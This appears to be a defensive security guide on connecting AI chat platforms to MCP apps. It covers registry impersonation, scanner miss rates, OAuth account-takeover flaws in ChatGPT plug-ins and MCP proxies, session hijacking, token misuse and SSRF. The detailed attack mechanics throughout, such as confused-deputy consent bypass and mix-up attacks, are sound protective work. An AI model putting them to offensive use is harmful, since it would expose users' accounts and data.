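A *registry* is a catalogue through which people or platforms find apps. Some registries store the apps' files, while others only link to them. Li and Gao collected 67,057 server listings from six registries and found weak checks on publishers and links. They counted 408 groups of servers with matching names, and in 80.6% of the groups the servers came from different developers. Many of these developers may simply have picked the same obvious name, but users cannot tell the servers apart by name.

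The links were a less visible problem. If a developer deletes or renames the account that a listing points to, someone else may be able to claim the old name, and the registry will send new users to that person's code. Some listings also exposed their owners' access tokens, which could let an outsider alter a genuine server. The registries did not keep checking that links still led to the original owner. Li and Gao built a scanner for servers from the four registries that only link to code. It identified 833 servers with exploitable flaws but only 18 with suspicious descriptions. The 18 are weak evidence that misleading descriptions are rare, since such descriptions need not look suspicious.

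Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the official public MCP registry as of August 2026, when it held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had silently changed a description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. 370 of them (4.2%) had moved their remote address to a different host under the same registry name.

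Most of these changes were probably innocent. A rewritten description counts as a silent change, and companies often switch hosting providers. Kraishan did not run the servers or establish that any had turned malicious. But a hostile takeover of the charts app would look the same in the registry as a routine move, and the protocol does not alert platforms that have already installed the app. The registry also doesn't record tool descriptions, so the firm cannot use it to check whether the wording that guides its model has changed.

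Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a serious security finding. Project size and age may partly explain this, since larger and older projects had more findings and have also had more to revise. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and found that 56% were real. Correcting for the false findings reduced the share of servers with a serious finding from 11.1% to about 7.6%.

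### How well scanners find malicious tools

A store or firm might want a scanner to do this checking. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners in February 2026. VirusTotal combines the results of many antivirus products, and Bandit and Semgrep search source code for risky patterns. The other three, from Tencent, Cisco and AntGroup, are made for apps that connect to chat models and use language models to read the apps' code and descriptions.

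The test set had 1,300 standalone malicious tools and 5,727 real tools with a malicious function added, covering 13 kinds of harm such as stealing files or deleting records. To measure false alarms, Hu and colleagues used 4,846 ordinary tools from 1,147 code repositories and counted at most one alarm per repository. The table gives averages across all kinds of harm and all categories of ordinary tool. The combined scanner raises an alarm if any of the six scanners does.

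| Scanner | Standalone malicious tools missed | Altered real tools missed | False alarms on ordinary repositories | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | over 99% | 0% | 31% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% | 75% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% | 42% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% | 41% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | under 1% | 45% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% | 38% |
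| Combined | 26% | 8% | 66% | 81% |

Bandit's results on the altered tools overstate its ability to detect the alterations. It flagged 63% of ordinary repositories, so it would have flagged many of these tools before anyone altered them. To check that such alarms were false, two of the researchers read 200 tools that the combined scanner had flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

The accuracy column is also a poor guide to buying a scanner, because about 86% of the test items were malicious. Suppose a store holds 1,000 apps and 10 of them are real tools that someone has altered. At the rates in the table, the combined scanner would catch nine of the ten but also flag about 650 harmless apps. Cisco's scanner would catch about four and flag about six harmless ones. A reviewer could investigate ten alarms properly, so Cisco's scanner would probably be more useful here, even though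 its accuracy was only 45%. But it would miss most of the malicious apps, so a clean result would be very little evidence of safety.

Results also varied with the kind of harm. The combined scanner caught 95% of the standalone tools that sent a user's requests to an outside address, but only 24% of those that encrypted files. If the charts app runs on its maker's computers, the firm can't use a static scanner on it because the firm doesn't have the code.

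### What review, signing, pinning and a private registry can stop

*Store review* means that a marketplace's operator checks apps before listing them. *Signing* means that a publisher marks a release with a secret key, so that anyone can verify who released it and that nobody has altered it since. *Pinning* means recording the approved version of an app and its tool descriptions, and refusing any other version until someone has reviewed it. A *private registry* is the firm's own catalogue of approved apps, which are the only ones its staff and platform may use.

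| Form of impersonation | Store review | Signing | Pinning | Private registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied name or brand | Stops it if the store checks who owns the name | Helps if the firm knows which publisher to expect | No help if the firm approved the impostor | Stops staff from picking a copy, if the firm chose correctly |
| Claimed function or topic | Catches only blatant cases | No help | Prevents only later changes to the wording | Limits it, if the firm lists one app per function |
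| Colliding tool name | Little help, because the store cannot see what else is installed | Helps only if the platform tells tools apart by publisher | Catches a clashing name added later | Stops it, if the firm gives each tool a unique name |
| Change after approval | Helps only if the store reviews every update | Stops altered copies from outsiders, but not a bad release by the publisher | Stops it for local packages, and only partly for remote apps | Stops it for local packages, if the firm stores the approved copy |

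A review can catch only the problems the reviewer checks for, and several registries have accepted a test package from the company OX Security. Shen and colleagues recommend that registries reserve well-known names, tie each server's identity to a certificate or key, and audit existing listings for impostors. They also warn against exempting servers labeled "local" from identity checks, because an attacker can use that label too.

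A signature proves who published an app but doesn't show that the app is safe. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have signed all its versions, including the harmful ones. An app released under a genuine publisher's name can also be harmful. Postman makes software for testing APIs, and in November 2025 three harmful versions of its MCP server appeared. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists them under Postman's publisher prefix and links them to Shai-Hulud, a wave of attacks on npm packages. If attackers gain control of a publisher's release process, their version may well carry a valid signature.

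Pinning would have protected anyone who had approved version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp, but not a firm that first installed the package a day later and pinned the harmful version. A rule against installing any release less than two weeks old would have protected that firm, because the harmful version was public for about eight days before it disappeared. Such a waiting period also delays security fixes, so urgent ones need an exception. Pinning a skill doesn't pin the files it tells the user to download, and ClawHavoc put most of its malware in those downloads.

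With a remote app, the firm can pin the web address and the tool descriptions, but not the program behind them. Qu and colleagues use the term *tool integrity* for the guarantee that an app does only what it declares each time it runs, and they found that most defences for AI agents assume it. An admission check cannot provide this guarantee, so the firm has to consider what an app could do if the check is wrong.

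### Deciding on the charts app

The firm should first check the publisher's identity, starting from the charts company's own website rather than a store's search page. If the company's documentation links to the listing, the firm at least knows that the listing is the company's. If the company seems to exist only inside the store, the firm should look for another app. Popularity is a poor substitute for this check. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, and its security findings.

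The link from the documentation also identifies the app's source. The person who approves the app should record the full web address, or the full package name with its publisher prefix, because "the charts app" could refer to several apps by next month. The charts company offers both a remote service and a local program, and the firm chooses the remote service to keep the app from accessing Dana's files.

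The firm should next check what access the app requests. The charts app does not need access to a mailbox, a repository or a folder of documents to draw a chart from nine numbers, so a request for any of these is a reason to refuse it. The firm should also refuse the app if its setup instructions require an extra program from another source.

Somebody then has to read every tool description, including the notes on each input. Some platforms show only a server's name and an on/off switch, so the reader may have to ask the company for the text. A charting app's description should cover only charts, not "all business data", and no input should take the underlying records. A short trial with invented data is also worthwhile, with the usual tools installed but no real accounts connected. The tester should make some requests that need a chart and some that don't, and see which tool the model picks.

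To judge maintenance, the firm can check whether the company behind the app has fixed reported flaws and names a contact for new ones. It can also wait two weeks to see if the service stays up. In *Exposed by Design*, a survey from July 2026, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days. Many were presumably experiments, but a firm that relies on one for its monthly report will soon have to find a replacement quickly, with less time to check who runs it.

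Last, the firm needs a rule for updates. It should save the approved address and descriptions, and name one person to compare them with any new ones before the assistant uses the app again. For a local program, that person would also read the code changes. The NSA advises keeping an inventory of every installed server with its version and patch history, which for this firm could be a spreadsheet with three rows. Dana should also start a new conversation after removing or changing an app. Li and Gao tested four platforms and found that a platform could still call a tool that no longer existed, because the tool's name remained in the conversation history.

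If the charts app passes all these checks, the firm can admit it as a remote service that receives only totals, not the complaints themselves. If the app later became unsafe, it would then expose only nine totals. The firm could also draw the same chart in its spreadsheet program, which would avoid adding another publisher to check.

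## Linking a user's account without letting someone else take it

Dana can use the charts app without an account, but she has to link her repository account to the chat platform before the assistant can read or change a client's website. A flaw in the linking process can give her one-time code or access token to someone else.

In OAuth, the platform is the *client*. The *authorisation server*, which the repository may run itself, signs Dana in, asks for her consent and issues the token. Dana's browser carries messages between the two. Anyone can send her a link that starts or continues such an exchange, so each side has to check that a message belongs to the request it appears to answer.

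### The check at each step

Two of the checks rely on random values. The first is *state*, which the platform creates for each request and stores in Dana's browser session. The answer must include the same value. If the value is missing or isn't in her session, she didn't start that request and the platform should discard the answer.

The second is *PKCE* (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which ChatGPT uses to tie a one-time code to a secret, *v*, that it generates. ChatGPT sends only the hash of the secret, *c* = SHA-256(*v*), with its request for the code, and nobody can feasibly recover *v* from *c*. When ChatGPT redeems the code, it sends *v*, and the authorisation server checks that its hash matches *c*. In a weaker variant called "plain", *c* is the same as *v*, so anyone who sees the request learns the secret.

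*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the sign-in process into phases and names the checks that each phase needs. The table follows the paper and adds a check that MCP introduced in July 2026, on the *issuer* (the authorisation server that sent a response).

| Step | Check | What it ties together | What an attacker can do without it |
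|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The authorisation server establishes who the client is and which redirect addresses it may use | Client and addresses | Pose as the chat platform, or register an address of their own |
| Request | The platform stores a fresh state value in the user's session | Request and user | Make the platform complete a link that the user never started |
| Consent | The authorisation server names the client, the access and the destination, and asks again for each new client | User's decision and client | Get approval under a trusted name, or with no question asked |
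| Redirect | The authorisation server compares the redirect address exactly with the registered one | Code and client | Receive the user's code |
| Return | The platform compares the state and the issuer with the values it stored | Answer, request and server | Link the wrong account, or have the code sent to the wrong server |
| Exchange | The authorisation server demands the PKCE secret and accepts each code only once | Code and the program that requested it | Redeem an intercepted or used code |

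PKCE protects Dana only if the platform started the request. If an attacker starts it and gets her to finish it, the attacker has chosen the secret and can redeem the authorization code. Her protection then depends on limits on who can register a redirect address, and on a consent page that shows where the code will go.

### Three gaps in the 2023 plug-ins

In June 2023, according to TechTarget, researchers at Salt Labs, a division of Salt Security, found flaws in how ChatGPT plug-ins used OAuth. They reported three, each the fault of a different party.

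The first flaw was in ChatGPT itself, which did not confirm that the user had started installing a plug-in, according to a news report carried by Vulners. An attacker could have added a plug-in of their choice to someone else's account and, after sign-in, collected what that person shared with it as they kept working. The standard protection is a state value tied to the user's session.

The second was in PluginLab, a framework that companies used to build plug-ins. SiliconANGLE (2024) explains that PluginLab did not authenticate the user for whom it issued a code, so an attacker could obtain a code that represented somebody else. One affected plug-in, AskTheCode, connected ChatGPT to GitHub, and Salt Security reported that an attacker could have accessed a victim's GitHub account. SecurityWeek describes this as a zero-click attack, meaning that the victim did not have to do anything, so being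 careful at the consent page would not have prevented it.

The third flaw affected several plug-ins that did not validate redirect addresses. Salt Labs demonstrated it on Charts, a plug-in from Kesem AI. If a user followed an attacker's link, the authorization code would have gone to an address the attacker controlled, and the attacker could then have taken over the account associated with the plug-in.

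The researchers reported the flaws to OpenAI, PluginLab and Kesem AI in the summer of 2023, and the vendors released patches over the following months. Salt Labs published the findings in March 2024, days before ChatGPT stopped accepting new plug-in installations on 19 March. BetaNews reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaws, although misuse of a stolen token is hard to detect.

There is no evidence that the makers of AskTheCode or Charts were dishonest. A firm could have checked the publisher, read every description and still connected a plug-in that could let a stranger reach its code.

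The problem also extended beyond ChatGPT. *Back to the Future* (Luo, 2025) describes work presented in 2024 that found OAuth account mix-ups on 24 major platforms for smart homes, voice assistants, workflow automation and language-model plug-ins. The consequences included account takeover after a single click.

### How a shared identity can skip consent

The same class of flaw reappeared in remote MCP servers in 2025, in a more complicated form. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes account takeover flaws in servers run by several well-known organisations. Obsidian reported the flaws in July and August, and the vendors fixed them in late September.

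The problem arises because a chat platform may connect to thousands of apps, and its maker can't arrange an identity with each one in advance. MCP's early solution was *Dynamic Client Registration*, in which the platform sends its name and redirect addresses to the authorisation server, which immediately issues an identity. But most companies' existing authorisation servers don't offer this. Obsidian tested 660 and found that 27, or 4%, did. Companies had reason not to offer it, since open registration exposes them to spam and phishing.

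Many companies therefore use the MCP server as a *proxy*. It acts as an authorisation server for the chat platform and will register anyone. It connects to the company's real authorisation server as a single client, with the same fixed identity whichever platform is behind it.

Suppose Dana links the chat platform to the firm's repository through the proxy and approves "Repository Connector" on the repository's consent page. The repository stores her approval so that it can skip the consent page next time. Later, a stranger registers their own client with the proxy and gets Dana to follow a link. The repository receives a request from Repository Connector, which she has already approved, and shows no consent page. The proxy then issues a code for Dana's account and sends it to the stranger's address. The redirect check passes because the stranger registered that address for their client.

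This makes the proxy a confused deputy. The Model Context Protocol guidance lists four conditions that must all hold:

- the proxy uses one fixed identity with the outside service
- it lets clients register themselves
- the outside service remembers consent in a browser cookie
- the proxy doesn't ask for consent for each client before passing the user on

The required remedy removes the last of these. The proxy has to ask Dana about each client separately, in this order:

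1. Look up whether this user has approved this particular client.
2. If not, show a page with the client's name, the access it wants and the redirect address. Other websites must not be able to embed this page.
3. After she approves, and not before, create a random state value and store it in her browser session or on the server.
4. Send her to the outside service.
5. When she returns, compare the state value with the stored one. Refuse the request if it is missing or different, and delete the value after use.

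The third step has to come after approval because the proxy treats the stored value as evidence that this browser approved this client. If the proxy stores the value earlier, an attacker can bypass the approval page.

Asking for consent isn't enough on its own to prevent account takeover. Square's MCP server, which could query merchant data and process transactions, had a consent page but didn't verify that the person who approved a connection was the person who completed it. Anyone who had previously authorised the server could have given an attacker access to their Square account, including transaction history and bank details, with one click. Obsidian reported the flaw, but someone else had already reported it.

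Square's first fix restricted the redirect addresses that new clients could register, but it did not apply to existing clients. An attacker who had registered a client before the fix could still use the flaw. A company that tightens its registration rules also has to recheck or delete the old registrations.

A vendor that Obsidian doesn't name had no working consent step at either level, and the token from its MCP server contained the user's key for the underlying service. Anyone who stole the token could have used that key directly, bypassing any limits or logs on the MCP server.

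Obsidian also found that an attacker who controlled another web address under the same company's domain could sometimes defeat the session check by planting a cookie. The official guidance now requires proxies that record consent in cookies to lock each cookie to the exact host and specific client. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* separately reports the opposite danger, that flaws in a platform's own sign-in code let programs run on the user's machine.

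### What a test of 119 servers found

Obsidian's cases show that the flaws existed at large companies but not how common they were. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues searched two catalogues of internet-connected machines, FOFA and Shodan, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one an MCP greeting and identified 7,973 live remote servers. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools with no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or key, and about 30% (2,428) used OAuth.

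The detailed test covered only 119 servers. The researchers started with the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised open registration, since a program could not sign up with the rest automatically. They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no authentication, 7 that answered without any user interaction, and 573 that they couldn't test.

The researchers connected to these servers with VS Code's Copilot and recorded the traffic. Their software pieced together each sign-in from its messages, looked for missing protections, and sent altered requests to see whether the server refused them. People checked what the consent pages showed. The software raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 of them by hand. Every server had at least one confirmed flaw.

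| Category | Flaws found, with number of servers | Servers with any flaw in the category | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client registration | Any redirect address accepted from an anonymous client (114); client identity accepted although nobody had registered it (12) | 115 (96.6%) | Restrict redirect addresses and check that each client exists |
| Clients on users' own machines | PKCE missing or weakened (81); redirect address absent from the consent page (72) | 102 (85.7%) | Refuse requests without strong PKCE and always show the address |
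| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | Redirect address not strictly matched (28); code reusable (6); state weak or missing (3) | 34 (28.6%) | Exact matching, single-use codes and random state |
| Delegated authorisation, as in a proxy | PKCE required from the platform but not used with the outside service (12); unprotected routing data (7) | 18 (15.1%) | Use PKCE in both exchanges and keep routing data on the server |

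The counts for individual flaws add up to 335 rather than the reported total of 325, but the difference is too small to affect the pattern.

The paper gives no severity scores, so it is harder to judge how serious the flaws were. It reports nine entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, seven of them for open registration. Another is for a server that failed to validate redirect addresses or require PKCE. The ninth is for a customer database, outside the group of 119, that had no authentication and exposed more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Three case studies describe how combinations of flaws could lead to account takeover. The researchers did not take over real accounts, and they confirmed the full effect only in controlled environments.

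The 96.6% figure does not show that accounts could be taken over on that many servers. Even if a server lets a stranger register any redirect address, the victim must still follow a link and, on a well-built server, approve a page that names the stranger's address. Of the 119 servers, 114 accepted any address and 72 hid the address from the user, so at least 67 did both. That overlap is probably a better measure of the danger than either figure alone.

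The sample also limits what the study can show about other servers. Zhou and colleagues tested only servers with open registration, so the most common flaw was almost bound to appear as often as it did unless operators had restricted registration. Strict company access controls ruled out 316 servers, which may well have been better protected. The 119 servers tested are about 5% of the OAuth servers found, and the search would have missed servers on private networks. The firm has good reason to ask about a registration flaw, particularly if its repository's MCP server is a proxy, as 81 of the 119 were in some form, but it shouldn't conclude that the chance of one is 96.6%.

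### How the MCP rules changed

Some of these servers may have followed the rules in force when their developers built them. The first release of MCP, in November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) records that MCP added an authorisation framework based on OAuth 2.1 in March 2025.

The March rules required PKCE for all clients and validation of redirect addresses. They also recommended Dynamic Client Registration, which the Model Context Protocol text listed as something implementations "SHOULD" support, meaning that an implementer needs a good reason to leave it out. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), a server could also act as an authorisation server towards the platform and as a client towards an outside service, a proxy arrangement that later caused a lot of trouble.

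In June 2025 the Model Context Protocol (MCP) separated the two roles more clearly. It classed MCP servers as services that accept tokens and required them to tell platforms which authorisation server issues those tokens. According to the protocol's list of changes, platforms had to name the server for which they wanted a token, so that a malicious server could not obtain one meant for another. The new page of security guidance already described the MCP proxy problem. The warning was public before Obsidian reported its findings that summer, but well-known companies had missed it or not yet acted on it.

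The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol made Dynamic Client Registration optional instead of recommended, and recommended *Client ID Metadata Documents* as a replacement. It also added a way to request further permissions gradually. Obsidian credits the revision with giving explicit guidance on the risks Obsidian had found.

According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, the July 2026 revision formally deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, added the issuer check, and bound each client's stored credentials to the authorisation server that issued them. Deprecated features remain for at least twelve months, so servers can keep offering open registration well into 2027. Platforms also need time to add support, which Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes as still "being rolled out" on the day of release.

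Authorisation as a whole remains optional in MCP, so a reviewer can learn nothing about sign-in from a vendor's statement that its server "supports MCP", and little more from "supports OAuth". The reviewer has to ask which revision of the specification the server follows.

### What the newer rules require

With a Client ID Metadata Document, a platform identifies itself with a web address on its own domain, which leads to a short file listing the platform's name and permitted redirect addresses. When the platform asks to link Dana's account, the authorisation server fetches the file and checks the redirect address in the request against those listed. A stranger can't add an address to the file without controlling the platform's website. Under open registration, the server instead records whatever name and addresses the caller supplies.

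The method has two gaps. First, a stranger can publish a file on their own domain, and a server that accepts all domains will process it, so Dana has to notice the unfamiliar name. Second, some platforms run on the user's machine and receive the code at a local address. Another program on that machine can also use a local address, and the authorisation server can't detect which program is listening. Model Context Protocol (2025) states that these files cannot prevent such impersonation by themselves, which is why the redirect address on the consent page is important.

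Issuer validation guards against *mix-up attacks*, in which a hostile authorisation server tries to make a chat platform misidentify which server sent a response. If the attack succeeds, the platform might send the attacker the authorisation code for Dana's repository. Lauber's *Mix Up Attacks in MCP* identifies two conditions that the attack needs, and a chat platform may meet both. It deals with many authorisation servers, and it may receive all their responses at one redirect address. Model Context Protocol (2026) considers these attacks more common in MCP because one client typically works with many servers.

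The platform prevents this by recording the expected issuer before it sends Dana to sign in. The sign-in response includes the issuer's address, which the platform compares with the recorded issuer before it sends the code anywhere. The table, based on Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* and *Authorization* (2026), separates what the rules require from what they only recommend or allow.

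| Matter | Required | Recommended or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Use of metadata documents | Nothing | Platforms and authorisation servers should support them |
| Content of a document, if the platform uses one | A secure web address that matches the identity in the file exactly, a name and the redirect addresses | The platform may also prove its identity with a key |
| Checks by the authorisation server | Compare the identity and redirect address with the file, and show the redirect hostname to the user | Warn about purely local addresses; optionally accept only trusted domains |
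| Sending the issuer | A server that sends it must announce that it does | Authorisation servers should send it |
| Checking the issuer | The platform must compare any issuer it receives, and reject the answer if the server announced one but sent none | None |
| Stored client credentials | Use them only with the authorisation server that issued them | Show an error if pre-arranged credentials no longer match |

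The issuer rule lets the platform skip the check if an authorisation server neither announces nor sends an issuer. Requiring the check immediately would have broken connections to older servers, and the maintainers expect to make it mandatory in a later revision. Until then, the firm is protected only if the authorisation server sends its issuer and the platform checks it.

Under the rules, a platform should also prefer an identity arranged in advance with the particular service to a metadata document, and a metadata document to open registration. Arranging an identity in advance takes more effort, but that seems worthwhile for a service as important as the repository.

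### Reviewing the firm's repository connection

The firm can check most of this without attacking anything, by using a test account, reading the authorisation server's public settings and asking the vendor a few questions. The test account should have access to one repository with no client work in it.

1. Find out who runs each part. The reviewer should start the link from the chat platform's settings and note the domain of every page that appears. If the repository's maker offers its own MCP server, the firm should prefer it to a third party's. The reviewer should also ask whether the server is a proxy with one shared identity.

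2. Ask how the platform registers. An identity arranged in advance is the best answer, and a metadata document is the next best. If the server still allows open registration, the vendor should be able to explain which redirect addresses it accepts and whether it rechecked older clients when it introduced the restriction.

3. Read the consent page. It should name the chat platform, list the access and show where the code will go. "An application wants to connect" is not enough, because a stranger's request would look identical.

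4. Link the test account from a second chat platform. The server should ask for consent again and name the second platform. If the link completes without a question, the firm shouldn't connect real accounts until the vendor explains why. This is the cheapest test for the proxy flaw, although passing it doesn't prove that the server also ties the approval to the right browser.

5. Check the published settings for PKCE. They should list the SHA-256 method and not "plain". Under the MCP rules a platform must refuse to proceed if the settings list no method at all. The listing doesn't prove that the server rejects requests without PKCE, so the vendor should confirm that separately, along with exact redirect matching, single-use codes and the state check.

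6. Check that the authorisation server announces the issuer, and ask the platform's maker whether its product validates it. If the answer to either is no, the firm should be more reluctant to connect unfamiliar apps on the same platform, since a mix-up attack needs a hostile authorisation server among those the platform uses.

7. Start with the smallest scope. If a server doesn't specify which permissions a request needs, the rules tell platforms to ask for every permission the server lists as supported. Dana might then grant write access to all the client websites just to have one file summarised. The firm should begin with read access to the repositories the assistant needs. It should also look again whenever the platform asks for more, because the platform normally requests the new permissions together with the old ones.

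8. Give staff one rule for links. They should connect accounts only from the platform's own settings and close any consent page that appears after they follow a link in a message. This won't help where a flawed proxy shows no page, so Dana should also remove the connector's permission at the repository if she stops using it. Without a remembered approval, the repository has to ask her again.

The fourth and seventh checks deserve the most time. If the consent page is missing, a stranger could get Dana's access without her noticing, and the scope determines whether that stranger could only read a client's website or also rewrite it. If the repository's own server fails the fourth check and the vendor has no fix, Dana can keep copying code into the chat by hand, which is slower but requires no token.

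## Letting an app check who is really calling

Once Dana has linked her account, the platform holds a token and the repository's MCP server starts receiving requests. Those requests may not come from the platform. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* points out that an MCP server is a web API that accepts requests from any client. A person with a short script can therefore send the same messages as a chat platform.

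For every request, the server has to establish who the user is, which software is acting for that user, and what the user has allowed that software to do. Confirming one of these doesn't confirm the others. A thief's software may be using Dana's real account, or the real platform may request a repository that Dana never gave it access to.

The sender fills in the client details in each MCP request, along with any statement about which model wrote it, so neither settles the second question. If the firm has approved only one model, it has to enforce that in the platform's settings, because the repository normally can't verify which model wrote a request.

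### Five ways to mistake the caller

| Failure | What the app wrongly believes | What its log shows |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | Anyone who can reach the app may use it | A network address, with no user or platform |
| Session number used as proof of identity | Whoever sends the number opened the session | Dana's session doing what someone else requested |
| Token for another service accepted | Any valid token permits calls to this app | Dana's name and a valid token, as in a proper call |
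| Token passed on unchanged | The app that holds the token is the one it was made for | The platform's identity, with no trace of the app in between |
| One service credential for all users | Every request with the credential deserves the credential's full power | The same service account for everyone's actions |

Only the first of these looks suspicious in a log. In the other four, an investigator would find a plausible name next to each action, which could be worse than finding no name if the firm blames Dana for something she didn't do.

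### Servers that ask for nothing

Zhou and colleagues' figure of about two in five remote servers without authentication is probably not an overestimate. Aleinikov (2026), in *MCP Server Security Best Practices (2026)*, uses data from an MCP directory and reports that 53% of 8,774 remote servers had no authentication in December 2026. *Exposed by Design* reports a higher share, 91.8% of 414 tested servers, but it counts servers without OAuth, some of which may require a fixed key. About 70% of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' sample lacked OAuth.

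Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. The exposed customer database was an exception, and its owner had meant it for internal use. Open servers can also expose tools. *Exposed by Design* counted 687 tools that could run system commands with no access controls.

Attackers look for such servers. The security company Wiz set up decoys and recorded live attacks on MCP servers and LiteLLM, another piece of AI infrastructure. According to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026), the attacks included credential theft, command execution and cryptocurrency mining.

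Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI workflows, had automatic login on by default, so an anonymous request returned a session with full administrator rights. Trent (2026) explains in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* that earlier fixes made the credentials expire sooner, but Langflow still issued them to anonymous callers. IBM's bulletin of October 2026 lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 as affected. Operators should both update Langflow and turn off automatic login. They should also treat administrator entries in older logs as possibly coming from anonymous callers.

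### A session number is not a name

Before the July 2026 revision, an MCP server could give each client a session number. The client sent this number with later messages so the server could find the right conversation. *Session hijacking* means using someone else's number to act in their session.

The official Python software kit for MCP allowed this. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026) says the kit matched each request to a session by number alone, without comparing the caller's token with the one that had opened the session. Someone with their own valid account could have sent messages in Dana's session and, on one of the two affected transports, read the answers. The numbers were random, so an attacker first had to find one, perhaps in a log.

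Version 1.27.2 of the kit records who opened each session and gives anyone else the same "not found" response as for a session that doesn't exist. But a hosted chat platform may use one OAuth identity for thousands of users. The developer must then ensure the kit also receives the user's identifier from the token, or it can't distinguish between users on the same platform. The official Ruby kit had a similar weakness, which GCVE's *CVE-2026-33946* describes as insufficient session binding.

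An intruder can also use a session to send text to the model. If several servers share a message queue, the intruder may be able to add a message under Dana's session number, which her platform will then receive as a reply from the app. The Model Context Protocol guidance forbids using sessions for authentication, requires servers that implement authorisation to verify every request, and recommends storing session data under the user's identifier together with the session number.

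The July revision removed protocol sessions, but Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that it also left more of the enforcement to developers. For example, on 20 October 2026 the maintainers of the official TypeScript kit announced five flaws. The kit matched each answer to its request by a message number, and clients normally count from zero. If a developer shared one server object among all clients, two clients could use the same number and one could receive the other's answer.

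According to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), the official examples had recommended this arrangement. Version 2.3.0 blocks sharing of the object, so an affected server stops working after the update until its developer changes the code. This is inconvenient, but safer than an update that leaves the flaw in place unnoticed.

### Tokens for another service

A token's *audience* is the service that should accept it. Suppose Dana has linked the mail service and the repository, and her firm's authorisation server issues tokens for both. If the repository checks only that the signature is valid, anyone who obtains her mail token can use it there too. If none of the apps checks the audience, a break-in at the least secure one exposes all the others.

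*Resource indicators*, defined in the internet standard RFC 8707, prevent this. When the platform requests a token, it names the server it will call. The authorisation server writes that name into the token, and the receiving server rejects any token that names a different server. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires servers to make this check, but tokens are tied to a server only if the authorisation server supports resource indicators. Three flaws from 2026 show how this protection can fail at different points.

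At the receiving end, the TypeScript kit didn't check a token's audience at all, and its new check is off by default. As KIberblick explains, a developer has to turn the check on and also pass it the token's audience. If the developer does only one of these, the server rejects every request.

FastMCP, a popular framework for building servers, ignored the server that the client had named and issued tokens for a general address instead, so a token could work at several servers, according to GCVE's *GHSA-5H2M-4Q8J-PQPJ* (2026). The fix is to issue the token for the server named in the request.

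The third case was an OAuth package called better-auth. GitLab's *GHSA-p2fr-6hmx-4528* (2026) reports that a client could complete a normal sign-in and then request a token for any service on a general list, even one the user's approval had never covered. The token would have passed the receiving service's check because it named that service, and only the issuer had a record of what the user had approved. The issuer therefore has to compare the requested audience with that approval, including when it renews a token.

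### Tokens passed along

*Token passthrough* happens when an MCP server forwards the token it received from the platform to another service. This saves the developer from obtaining a second token, and everything appears to work.

When an MCP server forwards tokens without checking them, the service that receives them can no longer tell who is calling. Its logs may show the platform when the MCP server made the request, and it may apply its per-caller limits to the wrong caller. The MCP server may not be able to tell its clients apart either, because it can't necessarily read a token that another service issued. Someone with a stolen token can also fetch data through the server, so that the requests appear to come from the server's address.

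Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* forbids token passthrough. An MCP server must accept only tokens meant for it, and its own requests to another service must use a separate token issued by that service's authorisation server. The repository connector would thus hold two tokens for Dana, one it receives from the platform and one it sends to the repository. A thief who steals the first can't use it directly at the repository.

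### One key for everybody

The connector could avoid per-user tokens by using a single service account with access to every client website. This is quick to set up, and a fixed key can be reasonable when one person uses the server. With several users, though, the connector has to identify who is making each request and check what that person is allowed to do. The repository can't do this, because every request comes from the same account.

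A shared key is also hard to withdraw. If a contractor leaves with a copy, the firm has to replace the key, which interrupts everyone's work, and the old log entries won't show which requests the contractor made. If the repository offers no alternative, the firm should at least use a separate account for each client website and record Dana's name in the connector's own log.

### When the app's position in the network counts as proof

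Some internal services don't require a token because only machines inside the organisation can reach them. They treat a caller's network position as proof of identity. *Server-side request forgery* (SSRF) exploits this by making an app send requests that the attacker couldn't send from outside. The internal service accepts each request as the app's own and logs the app's address.

In October 2026, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported that five organisations had fixed this type of flaw in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the flaw arose in each case because the server accepted a web address, or part of one, from the model and built a request from it without checking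 where the address really led.

Google's server for querying databases didn't restrict redirects or check the destination's network address. Google rated the flaw high severity, and its fix added lists of allowed and blocked addresses and a guard against domain names that switch to a different address after the check. JPMorgan's documentation server had two tools that fetched pages. One checked the site against an approved list, but the other fetched any address it was given. Weaviate's fix limited one module's settings to Google's own hosts.

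Mohiuddin predicted in May that unrelated teams would keep making this mistake because the design of MCP servers makes it easy to make. Five cases fit that prediction, but they don't show how common the flaw is, because one researcher found them all while looking for it. Google confirmed its case in a public advisory, but much of the detail on the others comes from Mohiuddin. Some findings at other organisations are still unresolved.

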